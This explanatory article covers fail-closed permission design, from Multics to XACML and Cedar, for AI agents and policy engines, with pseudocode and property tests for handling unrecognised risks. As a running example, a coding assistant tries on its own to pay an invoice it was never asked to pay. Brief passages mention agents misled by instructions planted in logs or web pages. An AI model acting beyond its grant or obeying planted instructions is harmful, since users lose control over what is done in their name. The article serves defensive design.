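# Fail-closed permissions: why approval for known risks should not extend to unrecognised ones

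## What do fail-closed and fail-open mean in a permission system?

A permission system decides whether a person or program may carry out an action on a computer, such as opening a file, sending a message or spending money. Operating systems, company networks and phones all have one, as do AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user. Usually an existing rule settles the request, but sometimes none does, either because nobody foresaw the action or because the check itself failed. A fail-closed system then refuses the action or asks a person, while a fail-open system allows it. Under the fail-closed principle, approval for a limited set of risks does not extend to risks the system does not recognise.

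Suppose a software assistant is helping someone with a project, and on the first day the user approves reading and editing the project's files. That recorded approval is a grant. The system sorts actions by the harm they could cause, under labels such as "reads files", "edits files" and "deletes files". Each label is a risk category, and the full list of labels at a given time is the system's vocabulary. The user's grant is a narrower grant because it covers only two of the categories. A week later, the assistant finds an unpaid hosting invoice in the project folder and tries to pay it. This attempt is a request. One component of the system evaluates the request and returns a verdict of allow, deny or undetermined.

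What happens to the payment depends first on whether the rules list what is allowed or what is forbidden. An allowlist names the permitted actions, such as reading and editing files. The system refuses everything else, which is called default deny, so it blocks the payment. With a denylist, the system allows everything except the actions named. If the list names only deleting files and installing software, the payment goes through. The two lists can give the same result for every action their writers considered and still differ on one that nobody anticipated, such as the payment.

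### Three situations under one name

A payment can lack a clear permission for three quite different reasons, and people use "fail-closed" for all of them.

Sometimes no rule matches, as when the vocabulary contains "makes payments" and the system attaches that label correctly, but the grant does not include it. The default then applies, although "fail" is a slightly odd word for this because nothing has broken.

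Sometimes a risk is unrecognised because the vocabulary has no category for it. For example, a developer might add a payment tool after drawing up the list of categories. A good classifier then labels a payment "unknown", but a poor one returns the nearest label. Since a payment leaves the computer as web traffic, that label might be "opens a web page", and the system would then apply the wrong rule. Even if the classifier returns "unknown", the system still needs a formal test of whether the grant covers the request, meaning that the grant allows it without a new decision.

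Sometimes a check returns no verdict because the component running it crashes, times out or cannot read its rules. The outcome then depends on the program that requested the verdict. If the program stops an action only when it receives "deny", the action goes ahead. If it proceeds only when it receives "allow", the action is blocked. The two versions behave identically as long as every check returns "allow" or "deny".

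A system can be closed in one of these situations and open in another. The assistant might run on a strict allowlist, but classify payments as "opens a web page" (which the user approved long ago) and approve requests whenever the checker times out. Its vendor could still truthfully advertise default deny. A denylist system that halts all work when its checker crashes is closed in that situation but open to unforeseen actions. Calling a system fail-closed without naming the situation therefore leaves out most of the information.

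Multics, an early time-sharing system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, failed closed in all three ways, at different levels of the machine. It let many people use one computer at once and share files selectively. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) describes how the system compared a running program's identifier with the names on a file's access control list and refused access if it found no match. The processor trapped every instruction code outside the legal set, which is roughly the hardware equivalent of refusing an unrecognised request. The link between processor and memory tended to stop on an error instead of continuing with wrong data. The three design decisions are separate, and the paper mentions the last two in a footnote on hardware faults, far from the access rules.

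### From Glaser to Saltzer and Schroeder

Multics is also where the principle took shape. It is usually credited to Edward Glaser, who worked on the system, and dated to 1965. The attribution comes from a 1975 tutorial by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* reprints the tutorial's design principles with the attribution. Glaser's two-page 1967 conference paper, *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system*, does not state the principle, but it does describe the mechanism that embodies it, a list attached to each file that defines every authorised user and how that user may gain access.

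Saltzer published the idea in 1974 as the first of five design principles: "Base the protection mechanisms on permission rather than exclusion." He adds that the team articulated its principles during the project, not before it. A year later he and Schroeder extended the list to eight and named this one "fail-safe defaults". Smith (2012), in *Security Design Principles*, reviewed the list against current textbooks and practice and judged that three of the eight no longer play a central role, among them simplicity and the full checking of every access. Fail-safe defaults was not one of the three, though Smith's own textbook gives it the narrower name "deny by default".

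The argument is almost word for word the same in 1974 and 1975, and the first of its two parts concerns omissions. A large system will always contain objects that nobody considered properly, so the default will determine whether they are accessible. A forgotten object is accessible if the rules list exclusions and inaccessible if they list permissions. Saltzer also argues that a designer who has to say why an object should be accessible works more carefully than one who only has to think of reasons against access.

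An error in a mechanism that grants permissions tends to refuse someone who should have got in. That person notices at once, so people can repair the error. An error in a mechanism that excludes people tends to admit someone who should have stayed out, and such errors can accumulate unnoticed for years. The 1975 text explains why in its case for simple designs: normal use rarely includes attempts to take an improper path.

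Multics contained a small exception that shows the difference. The owner of a file could give a whole project read and write access and add a separate entry that shut out one member. Saltzer concedes in a footnote that this breaks his first principle, but the designers kept it because listing every member except the unwanted one was clumsy. Suppose the owner mistypes a name. If the mistake is in an entry that admits a colleague, the colleague cannot open the file and asks why. If it is in the entry that shuts someone out, that person can still read and change the file under the project's general permission and has no reason to mention it. Multics had once warned owners about entries for people who did not exist, which would have caught some of these mistakes, but the designers removed the warning because it revealed who had an account. Windows makes a similar compromise. Smith notes that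 its "deny" right gives users an easy way to take back an inherited permission, but the resulting mixture of rules is harder to interpret.

### How well the argument holds up

Mistakes in an allowlist tend to fail closed, but an entry that is too broad fails open. For example, an entry that reads "may use any tool in this project" would allow the assistant's payment. Default deny blocks what people forgot to consider, but it doesn't stop them from granting too much. Saltzer lists among the weaknesses of Multics the number of choices facing a user who wanted to protect a file, and warns that a confused user could write an overly permissive specification and discover the mistake too late.

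The argument also rests on the assumptions that a refused user complains and that someone then corrects the rule. Shen, Shan and Zhou broadly support this in *Multiview*, a paper on diagnosing mistaken refusals. They write that users tell administrators when the system refuses them but rarely notice or complain about permissions they should not have, which come to light after an attacker has exploited them. They offer this as background from experience and do not measure it. In *Defensive programming and design, part 1*, a set of university lecture slides, McCamant calls incentives the "more subtle reason" for refusing when in doubt, presumably because a person locked out has a motive to get the error fixed and a person wrongly let in does not.

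But a user who is wrongly refused access may work around the refusal instead of reporting it. *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 people's experiences in a multinational company, starts from the observation that the people who make security decisions often don't see problems with authorisation. Bartsch, in a thesis on authorisation in organisations, reports that staff typically share passwords when a restriction gets in the way of their work. Saltzer warned in 1974 that if a single administrator has to set all the permissions, that person becomes a bottleneck and users get into the habit of bypassing them. In each of these cases, the user notices the mistaken refusal immediately, as the argument predicts, but the person who could correct it never hears about it. Sharing a password is worse than leaving the refusal uncorrected, because it replaces a visible refusal with access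 that no rule records.

If the user does complain, the administrator still has to change the rule by the right amount, and the evidence on this is discouraging. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that many of the security errors administrators introduced while fixing refusals came from trial and error, as they loosened settings until the complaint went away. The study attributes much of the problem to refusal messages that don't specify what was missing. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which 38.1% of such repairs introduced a security misconfiguration. They also describe an online question about a refusal by the Apache web server, where the top-voted answer was to switch off Apache's access control completely.

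One of their examples shows how this kind of error happens. Alice, a graduate student and volunteer, needs to see the applications an organisation received in 2021, but she is denied access because only staff may open the directory. Any of three changes would resolve her complaint. The safest is a new rule for the 2021 directory alone. Letting her see every year's applications is less work, and an administrator who misunderstands her role may simply add her to the staff group.

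Shen and colleagues gave 20 participants, 11 professionals and 9 graduate students, five access problems taken from real cases. Without help, 44.0% of the fixes were insecure. With the researchers' diagnostic tool, which shows several possible changes and what each would newly permit, the figure fell to 2.0%, and diagnosis took 62.0% less time on average. The sample is small and the tool's designers ran the test, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Still, the size of the drop suggests that insecure fixes result less from carelessness than from how little administrators can see when they make the repair.

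Mistaken permissions tend to stay hidden, as the second argument claims, and nothing in these studies contradicts that. Mistaken refusals are visible to the person refused, but getting the rule right depends on that person being able to reach someone with authority, and on a message that identifies the missing permission. Without either, a fail-closed system can end up with looser rules than anyone would have written originally, after a few rounds of complaint and repair.

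### A fail-safe door is a fail-open door

The name "fail-safe defaults" has caused confusion because locksmiths use "fail-safe" for the opposite behaviour. The two main types of electric strike, the part of a door frame that holds the latch, respond differently to a power cut. A fail-safe strike needs current to stay locked, so anyone can push the door open when the power fails. A fail-secure strike needs current to unlock, so the door stays locked, though people inside can usually still leave by the mechanical handle. The first type protects people in a fire, while the second protects the building's contents in a burglary. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default behaves like the fail-secure strike, because it refuses access when nobody has given permission.

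The terms "fail-closed" and "fail-open" avoid the confusion because they describe only what the system does. "Safe" adds a judgement about whom or what the system should protect, and that judgement can differ between the two sides of the same door. Smith illustrates the 1975 principle with a shop's emergency exit, which people inside may use to get out in an emergency but outsiders cannot use to get in.

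Smith thinks the original principle is general enough to cover safety and control as well as access. Massacci disagrees, and the original wording supports his view because it refers to access decisions throughout. On his reading, the reasoning rests on an unstated premise that the system's purpose is to use information. Given that premise, refusal is safe because a user who is denied more information still has everything she had before. But when software controls physical things, a refusal can prevent someone from stopping a process that is already going wrong. Outages raise a related difficulty. The assistant's payment falls somewhere between these two cases, since refusing it leaves every file unchanged but also leaves the hosting invoice unpaid.

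## When does a grant cover a request whose risk is unrecognised?

Software has to decide whether the grant covers the assistant's attempt to pay the hosting invoice, so coverage needs a definition exact enough to program. The vocabulary K is the set containing "reads files", "edits files", "deletes files" and "opens web pages". The grant G is the set the user selected from K, here "reads files" and "edits files". R is the set of risks that the classifier attached to the request. The grant covers the request only if every member of R is also in G (R ⊆ G).

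When the assistant edits a file, R contains "reads files" and "edits files". Both are in G, so the edit goes ahead. To pay the invoice, the assistant must read it and send money. K has no category for sending money, so R contains "reads files" and "unknown", a reserved label that is never in K. G contains only categories from K, so it cannot contain "unknown", and the test fails.

That argument holds whichever boxes the user ticked, even if she ticked all of them. A grant equal to K is still narrower than an unlimited grant, because it allows only the risks the system knows. It doesn't cover a request with even one unrecognised risk, however many approved risks the request also carries. If the user wants every request to go through without a question, the system needs an unlimited grant, which is a marker that makes it skip the test.

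The definition checks risks one at a time, so it misses those that arise only from a combination. Reading a private file may be acceptable, and so may opening a web page, but an assistant that does both can send the file's contents to a stranger. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about sequences of actions, using the example of an AI agent that has permission to restart a service and, following instructions planted in a log, restarts it so often that the service stays unavailable. Every risk label in these cases is familiar, so a rule about unrecognised risks does not stop them. A designer concerned about a combination has to give it its own category.

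### Risk levels and Denning's lattice

Many systems grade actions as low, medium or high risk instead of listing kinds of harm. A grant then covers any request at or below a set level. "Unknown" has no obvious place on this scale because it isn't an amount of harm. An unclassified action may be harmless, or it may be worse than anything labelled "high".

Lists and levels are two cases of one structure. Denning described it in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) for a different purpose, to stop confidential data from leaking into less confidential files. In her model, every file has a security class, and a relation between classes determines where data may flow. She argued that consistent flow rules form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound, the lowest class at or above both. The lattice also has a lowest class, L, and a highest class, H.

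Her first example is the military scale of unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, where the least upper bound of two levels is the higher one. In another example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each class is a set of these properties. The least upper bound of two classes is their union, so a mixture of medical and financial information may flow only into a file whose class includes both properties. She also describes a system called ADEPT, which combines the two approaches by pairing a level with a set of categories in each class.

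To use this for permissions, a designer puts risks and grants in the same lattice. The system takes the least upper bound of all the risks in a request and checks whether it lies at or below the grant. For sets this is the test R ⊆ G, and for levels it compares the highest risk with the ceiling. Denning shows that checking the combination gives the same answer as checking its parts separately. For data, she can justify this by how programs work: if values from two files may each move into a third, a program can multiply them there. That justification does not carry over to harms, as the leaked file shows, and Denning deliberately left some access rights, such as permission to run code, out of the model. Ordering risks and grants in a lattice therefore gives no reason to think that the labels capture all the danger.

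### Two places for "unknown"

A designer can place "unknown" at the top of the order, above "high", so that only an unlimited grant covers a request labelled "unknown". Denning's class H is similar, because information may flow into it from every other class but may not flow out. Combining "low" with "unknown" gives "unknown", so mixed requests need no special treatment.

The new element for "unknown" must sit strictly above all the others. In a lattice of sets, the top element is the full set of known categories, so a designer who reuses it for "unknown" lets unrecognised risks through for anyone who has approved every known category. Treating "unknown" as "high" has the same effect for users whose ceiling is "high".

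The alternative is to rank "unknown" neither above nor below any other level. A grant then covers unknown risks only if it explicitly includes "unknown", so it needs both a ceiling for known risks and a separate yes or no for unknown ones. The request also needs two parts, because no single level can express "medium and unknown". ADEPT's pairs have the same structure. OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for building AI coding agents, works this way and raises an error if a program tries to rank "unknown" against another level.

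That error is a sensible precaution. On an ordinary scale, "the risk is not above the ceiling" and "the risk is at or below the ceiling" mean the same thing, and programmers use whichever is convenient. The two tests give different results when the risk can't be compared with the ceiling. An "unknown" risk is neither above "medium" nor at or below it, so code that refuses only when the risk is above the ceiling lets the payment through, while code that allows only risks at or below the ceiling blocks it.

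The two designs differ most for a user who once clicked "allow everything". If "unknown" is at the top of the risk scale, her grant is unlimited, and the assistant can pay an invoice a year later without asking, even if no payment tool existed when she clicked. If "unknown" is incomparable with the other levels, the click may only raise the ceiling to "high" and leave the separate permission for unknown risks off. The assistant then asks her about the payment, and she may feel that she has already answered. Either outcome could be what she wanted, but when she clicks, she can't tell which grant she is giving, because both allow every action that the system recognises.

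The fail-closed principle covers only approvals for a limited set of risks, so it doesn't settle which of these outcomes should follow from an unlimited grant. It does forbid turning a limited approval into an unlimited one by accident. A button that ticks every known category should therefore store only those categories, and one that removes the limit should warn the user that she is also approving actions the system cannot identify.

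### The payment in code

For lists of categories, the whole test takes a few lines.

```
function covers(G, R):
    if G is UNLIMITED: return true
    if R is missing: return false
    for each risk in R:
        if risk is not in G: return false
    return true

G = {reads files, edits files}
R = classify(payment)          # {reads files, unknown}

if covers(G, R): make the payment
otherwise: ask the user
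```

The loop finds "reads files" in G and moves on. It doesn't find "unknown", so the function returns false and the assistant asks. The check for a missing R handles the case where the classifier crashed and returned nothing. Small changes to this program can reverse the result, and a developer can have a decent reason for each one.

Suppose the program also shows an icon for each risk, and it crashes on labels that have no icon. A developer fixes the crash by deleting every label outside K before the test runs. R shrinks to "reads files", and the payment goes ahead. If "unknown" had been the only label, R would be empty, the loop would have nothing to check, and the function would return true. That result is mathematically correct, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Denning similarly defines the least upper bound of no classes as L, the lowest class. An empty R is fine when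 the classifier checked for risks and found none. After the developer's fix, it can also mean that the classifier found something it couldn't identify.

When a system uses risk levels, the usual mistake is to give "unknown" too low a number. A program might store low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 and use 0 for "unknown", perhaps because languages such as Java and Go set a numeric field to 0 until the program fills it in. Zero is below every ceiling, so even the strictest grant covers the payment. Any number above 3 would put "unknown" at the top, as the first design requires.

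The third error occurs when a classifier cannot return "unknown" and labels the payment "opens web pages" because it is web traffic. The user's grant doesn't include that category, so the system still asks her for approval, but the question is misleading. If the grant did include it, the payment would go through without a question. Later code cannot recover the information the classifier discarded, and the error is harder to find than the other two because the request looks normal by the time it reaches the coverage test.

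A second check that doesn't depend on the classifier limits the damage. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an AI agent's action must match the user's request and satisfy a fixed policy. The paper sketches a proof that even a compromised classifier cannot get an action accepted if the policy denies it. The classifier can still fail to narrow what the policy allows, so a policy that permits all web traffic would leave the payment unprotected. The design also never executes an action immediately when the classifier's confidence is too low, but this doesn't help if the classifier gives the payment the wrong label with high confidence.

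### Properties that tests can check

A programmer could write a test for the payment alone, but the next unrecognised action will be something else. Property-based testing checks a general statement against many generated inputs. The definition of coverage suggests three such statements:

- Adding an unrecognised risk never turns a refusal into permission.
- Removing information never widens access.
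- Enlarging K never enlarges an existing grant.

Each becomes a short test, where N stands for categories that the designers add later.

```
test 1: for random G and R, and a label u outside K
    if covers(G, R) is false,
    then covers(G, R + {u}) must be false

test 2: for random G and R
    R2 = R with one label replaced by "unknown"
    if covers(G, R2) is true,
    then covers(G, R) must be true

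test 3: for random G from K, and random R from K + N
    before = covers(G, R) with vocabulary K
    after  = covers(G, R) with vocabulary K + N
    if after is true, then before must be true
```

The tests should run the same code as live requests, including any clean-up between the classifier and the coverage function, because the developer with the icon problem deleted the labels during that clean-up.

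The first test catches a program that averages risk scores, where adding an unknown risk with a score of 0 can pull a high-risk request below the ceiling. But it misses all three errors described above. If the program deletes unfamiliar labels, adding one changes nothing, so a refused request stays refused. The same is true if the program takes the highest level and counts "unknown" as 0. If the program maps the new label to a known category, the request is still refused because the risk that caused the refusal is still there.

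Dropping the condition fixes this. For every grant except an unlimited one, covers(G, R + {u}) must be false whatever the answer was before. This stronger version exposes the first two errors when the generator adds an unknown label to a request that the grant covers. It exposes the third when the grant also includes the category that the program substitutes. The second test can also find all three errors. For example, the user's grant does not cover "deletes files", but when the test replaces that label with "unknown", the label-deleting program removes the unknown label and allows the request.

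The third test checks for grants that appear on screen as allowlists but are stored as denylists. A developer might save a user's choice as "everything except deleting files" because that is shorter than a list of what the user allowed. When the designers add "makes payments", the saved choice allows payments, although the user never chose them.

Grants that use levels can violate this property even when the code has no bugs. Suppose the designers add the category "makes payments" and rate it "medium". Before the change, payments were "unknown", so the system asked a user with a medium ceiling before making one. Now her ceiling covers payments, so her grant allows more even though nobody changed it. To prevent this, the system has to save which categories existed when the user approved the ceiling and treat later ones as unknown for that grant.

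All these tests depend on the program that generates the inputs. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026), in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, point out that a generator may be able to produce every valid input yet almost never produce the ones that matter. One of their example generators produces whole numbers by stopping at 0 half the time and otherwise adding one and repeating. It can reach any number, but it exceeds 30 only about once in two billion tries. A generator that takes risk labels only from K is worse because it never produces an unrecognised one, so the stronger version of the first test would miss every error above. Random strings also work poorly, because hardly any of the resulting requests contain risks that the user approved. Starting from a request that the grant covers and adding one unfamiliar label works better. Ng and colleagues built a library that lets programmers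 prove that a generator produces a given feature with at least a certain probability.

They applied the library to Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services whose developers also prove properties of the language. *Cedar* (2024) reports proofs that the system allows a request only if a permit policy matches it, and otherwise denies it. The proofs cover all inputs, whereas tests only sample them, and the developers found several bugs while writing the proofs. But the proofs concern a mathematical model, so the developers also compare the model with the working program, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes. Even with this comparison, a payment mislabelled as "opens web pages" would go undetected, because the proofs start from a finished request and hold even if its label is wrong.

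### Requests with missing information

The second property has the longest history of the three. *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, 2006) calls it safety. A policy language is safe if it grants an incomplete request only when it would also grant the complete one. Requests in a safe language therefore only need to be accurate ("tell no lies"), while those in an unsafe language must also be complete ("the whole truth").

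Tschantz and Krishnamurthi open with a university policy under which anyone who isn't a faculty member may enrol in courses. Suppose a request identifies the person as a student and doesn't mention faculty status. If anything not listed is treated as false, the student may enrol. Alternatively, the policy could give no decision until the request explicitly includes the fact that the person is not faculty. The first reading can let someone enrol merely because the system never checked their faculty status. The second avoids this, but someone has to list the things that are not true, and that list may be long. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi see an advantage in leaving the decision open, since the system can start with the facts it has and look up others only when a decision depends on them.

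They then proved that a simplified version of XACML, a standard language for access policies, is not safe. Their counterexample is a policy that denies doctors access to a log file and permits everyone else. A request that includes the role of doctor fails, but the same request succeeds if the role is left out. Policies written in first-order logic are safe under their definition, as are those in Lithium, a restricted form of it.

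If R is just a list of labels, the subset test for coverage fails in the same way as the log-file policy, because it treats a missing label as proof that the risk is absent. The user's grant doesn't cover a request labelled "reads files" and "deletes files", but it does if the second label is lost. The second test avoids this by replacing a lost label with "unknown" instead of removing it. This is safe because a narrower grant covers a request only if R contains no "unknown", which means that no label was lost and the request is already complete.

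The coverage function cannot detect that a label was lost earlier, because the loss leaves no trace. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi mention overzealous optimisation and coding errors among the reasons why facts go missing from requests. A classifier that answers yes, no or unknown for every category in K is more robust than one that returns only the risks it found, because the program can detect a missing answer and fill it with "unknown". The classifier also needs a final answer for effects that fit no category. Otherwise, the payment will be marked "no" in every category.

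The design that makes "unknown" incomparable also has a safety weakness. It lets a user approve "low and unknown" while refusing medium and high. Under this grant, the system stops a high-risk action if the classifier recognises it and allows the action if the classifier doesn't, so the grant fails the second test. A grant that includes "unknown" can pass only if it also allows every known level, which makes it unlimited. The other grants that pass are ordinary ceilings. The safe grants in this design are therefore exactly those that the simpler design, with "unknown" at the top, can express. A user who knows that unclassified actions in her project are nearly always harmless may still want the extra option, but it benefits anyone who can make a dangerous action hard to classify.

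The security framework of Du and colleagues deliberately gives unrecognised tasks more access than recognised ones, although it sorts whole tasks and not individual risks. Each known type of task has a list of permitted tools and limits on activity, based on past runs. A scheduling task might get only calendar tools. A task that matches no known type gets every available tool and the highest limits found in any category. Some protection against abuse remains, because Du and colleagues assume that the user's own request is trustworthy, and any limits the user stated, such as a spending cap, still apply. But if an attacker plants instructions in a web page during an unrecognised task, the agent has more tools for carrying them out.

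People can also withhold information on purpose. *PTaCL* (Crampton and Morisset, 2011) describes a company that opens its confidential files to its employees unless they also work for a direct competitor. An employee with both jobs is refused if her request lists both employers, but she gets access if she can leave out the competitor. The paper calls this an attribute-hiding attack. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) presents a tool that searches a policy for such openings and then tries to prove that none exist, which goes further than random tests can.

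A policy language can also rule out the attack for every policy written in it. *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (Crampton and Morisset, 2012) presents a language in which removing information can change an answer of allow or deny to "undetermined" but can never change deny to allow. The framework assumes that the system discards attributes it doesn't recognise, the same step that caused trouble in the payment program. Risk labels count against a request, so discarding one would otherwise make approval easier, but in this language a refusal can at worst become undetermined.

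Crampton and Morisset prove that no language with this guarantee can express every possible policy, unless it treats no request as containing less information than another. Their language also returns "undetermined" more often than a comparable XACML policy would, and the program enforcing the decision must then request the missing attributes or deny access.

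## What should a policy decide when a rule does not match or cannot be evaluated?

Organisations often keep their permissions in policies, sets of rules that a separate program, the policy engine, evaluates for each request. Several rules can be relevant to one request, and some may give no clear answer. Suppose the assistant now works for a company that has added "makes payments" to its vocabulary and written two rules. A permission allows the assistant to pay suppliers, and a prohibition forbids payments to any supplier whose status is "blocked". The assistant asks to pay the hosting invoice, but the supplier's record has no status. The permission clearly applies, but the prohibition cannot be evaluated without a status, and the engine still has to return a decision.

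### Why "permit" and "deny" are not enough

If a rule could return only "permit" or "deny", it would have to return one of them even for requests it has nothing to do with. For example, a payroll rule would have to return a decision when someone asks to read a calendar. If it returned "deny" and denials took priority, nobody could read the calendar. If it returned "permit", it might open the calendar to everyone.

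XACML, the standard policy language, has four verdicts: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate (OASIS, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01*, 2017). A rule returns NotApplicable when it doesn't match the request, and Indeterminate when the engine can't evaluate it, for instance because a required attribute (a fact such as the supplier's status) is missing. A syntax error in the policy or a function the engine doesn't support also produces Indeterminate.

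NotApplicable and Indeterminate have to be separate verdicts because the engine can safely ignore a prohibition that doesn't apply, but perhaps not one that it failed to evaluate. With an Indeterminate verdict, the engine may also list the attributes it lacked, and the program that sent the request can look them up and try again. The engine must not list an attribute that the program has already supplied, so the same exchange cannot repeat endlessly.

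The engine also records internally what a failed rule could have returned. A failed permission could have returned Permit but not Deny, and a failed prohibition could have returned Deny but not Permit. This matters when the engine combines the results.

### One missing attribute under four algorithms

A combining algorithm turns the results of several rules into one. Under deny-overrides, a single Deny outweighs any number of Permits, and permit-overrides does the reverse. Both can also return NotApplicable or Indeterminate. Two other algorithms, deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny, always return Permit or Deny. The first returns Permit if any rule does and Deny in every other case, while the second returns Deny if any rule does and otherwise Permit.

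For one permission and one prohibition, there are nine possible cases:

| Permission | Prohibition | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Deny | Deny | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit | NotApplicable | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Permit | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| NotApplicable | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
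| NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | Deny | Permit |
| NotApplicable | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Deny | Permit |
| Indeterminate | Deny | Deny | Indeterminate | Deny | Deny |
| Indeterminate | NotApplicable | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Deny | Permit |
| Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Deny | Permit |

If the company has marked the supplier's status as required, the permission returns Permit and the prohibition returns Indeterminate. Only deny-overrides takes the failed prohibition into account, and it returns Indeterminate because the prohibition might have produced a Deny. The other three algorithms return Permit. If a second permission had failed instead of the prohibition, deny-overrides would have ignored the error, since that rule could only have added another Permit.

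Deny-unless-permit is less strict than it sounds. It denies a request when no permission applies, but it also lets one Permit override everything else, including a prohibition that plainly applies.

All of this assumes that the company marked the status as required, but XACML treats attributes as optional by default. Each reference to an attribute in a policy has a setting called MustBePresent, which is false unless the policy's writer changes it. When it is false, the engine treats a missing attribute as an empty collection of values. Nothing in an empty collection equals "blocked", so the prohibition doesn't match and returns NotApplicable. Given a Permit and a NotApplicable, all four algorithms return Permit. Even with the most cautious algorithm, the company can therefore pay a blocked supplier whose status went missing, and see no error. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language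 (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a committee draft of a successor to XACML 3.0, keeps both the four algorithms and this default.

A company that wants a definite refusal can set MustBePresent to true, put the two payment rules in a policy that uses deny-overrides, and put that policy inside a set that uses deny-unless-permit. If the status is missing, the inner policy returns Indeterminate, and the outer set returns Deny because it did not receive a Permit. The disadvantage is that a Deny, unlike an Indeterminate, doesn't indicate that the requesting program could look up the missing status and try again.

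### Enforcement can undo the engine's caution

The engine returns a verdict, and another program, which XACML calls the policy enforcement point, makes or blocks the payment. OASIS defines three kinds of enforcement point. A deny-biased one makes the payment only on Permit, and a permit-biased one blocks it only on Deny. A base enforcement point makes the payment on Permit and blocks it on Deny, but the standard leaves its behaviour undefined for NotApplicable and Indeterminate.

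Suppose the company uses deny-overrides and has marked the status as required, so the verdict on the payment is Indeterminate. A deny-biased enforcement point blocks the payment, but a permit-biased one makes it despite both precautions. Under any of the other three algorithms, the verdict is Permit, and even a deny-biased enforcement point makes the payment because the verdict does not show that a prohibition could not be evaluated.

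Treating NotApplicable as permission, which OASIS says many web servers do, is also risky because a rule can fail to match a request it was meant to block. Suppose a rule blocks the address "/invoices" and someone requests "/public/../invoices", which leads to the same page. If the engine compares the text literally, the rule doesn't match, the verdict is NotApplicable and the server delivers the page. OASIS says this treatment may be safe only in a closed environment where every application writes its requests in exactly the form the policies use. Otherwise, it recommends adding a policy that returns Deny when nothing else matches.

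The XACML 3.0 standard is not entirely consistent on this point. A note in its security advice says that an enforcement point must deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit, but the section it cites also defines permit-biased enforcement points. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson wrote a formal definition of XACML 3.0 because they thought that English paragraphs in a standard lead to misinterpretation, and this note is evidence for their view.

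XACML is stricter about unfamiliar instructions. A verdict can come with tasks called obligations, such as recording the payment in a log. The enforcement point may act on a Permit only if it recognises the obligations and can carry them out, so an unrecognised obligation blocks the payment. The same wording applies to Deny. Read literally, it means an enforcement point should not deny access if it doesn't recognise an obligation attached to the denial, which the committee probably didn't intend.

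### Implicit deny in AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) Identity and Access Management (IAM), which controls access to customers' cloud resources, refuses any request that no policy allows. This is an implicit deny, and an administrator can reverse it by adding a permission. If a policy specifically prohibits the request, the refusal is an explicit deny, which no permission can override. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that IAM and the newer policy language Cedar share these rules, and that the order of the policies does not affect the result in either.

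AWS illustrates the rules with a photo-sharing application. Jane lets her friends view one of her albums. John is not a friend, so the application refuses him by implicit deny. Alice is a friend, and Jane has accidentally given her access to a photo of a receipt tagged "private". Alice still cannot see it, because an application-wide prohibition stops anyone from opening other people's private photos. Implicit deny alone would not have protected the photo, because Jane had given Alice permission.

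### When Cedar skips a prohibition

Cedar's final verdict is always Allow or Deny. Each policy, however, can return true, false or an error, and Cedar's documentation gives three rules for combining the results:

- Default deny: the engine refuses any request for which no permission returns true.
- Forbid overrides permit: if any prohibition returns true, the engine refuses the request whatever the permissions return.
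- Skip on error: the engine ignores a policy that returns an error.

A Cedar policy consists of a scope, which states the users, actions and resources it concerns, and optional conditions. The language is designed so that only conditions can produce errors. The company's two payment rules might look like this:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"assistant",
        action == Action::"pay", resource);

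forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.status == "blocked" };
```

The permission has no conditions and returns true. The prohibition's scope also matches the payment, so the engine tries to read the supplier's status. There is none, so the prohibition returns an error and the engine skips it. Because one permission returned true and no prohibition did, the verdict is Allow.

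When Cedar skips a permission it cannot evaluate, it fails closed, because the request is refused unless another policy permits it. When it skips a prohibition, it fails open, because it can approve a request that the prohibition would have blocked. Default deny still works correctly, but it only ensures that every approved request has a permission. Cedar therefore lacks the safety property that Tschantz and Krishnamurthi defined, since removing a fact from the request can turn a refusal into an approval.

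The prohibition in AWS's photo example has the same weakness. Its condition checks whether the photo's tags include "private". If the receipt has no tags attribute at all, the condition produces an error, the engine skips the prohibition and Alice sees the receipt. If the attribute exists but the list of tags is empty, the condition is false, with no error, and Alice still sees the receipt.

### The case for skipping

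Cedar's designers considered refusing every request for which any policy returns an error. They rejected this because an application that works well with 100 policies might suddenly refuse everything after someone adds a faulty 101st. Cedar instead skips a policy that returns an error, so a mistake affects only the policy that contains it. This choice seems firm, because skipping is the only mode in version 4.11.0 of Cedar's source code. It was not obvious at the time, though, as the developers debated other modes, according to a comment in that code.

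The argument is strong for permissions, because a faulty permission for one department should not lock out another, and skipping it cannot grant anything new. It is weaker for prohibitions, because ignoring one can allow the action its author wanted to stop. An engine could skip failed permissions and refuse requests when a prohibition fails, which is roughly how deny-overrides works in XACML. The designers' worry would then apply only to faulty prohibitions, which could still stop every request they cover, whether that is only payments or the whole application.

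Applications can add this behaviour themselves. Along with the verdict, Cedar returns diagnostics that identify each policy that produced an error, and the designers mention that an application may use them to reach a different decision. The company's program could do this:

```
response = authorize(payment)

if response.decision is Deny:
    refuse
else if any policy in response.errors is a prohibition:
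    refuse, or ask a person
else:
    make the payment
```

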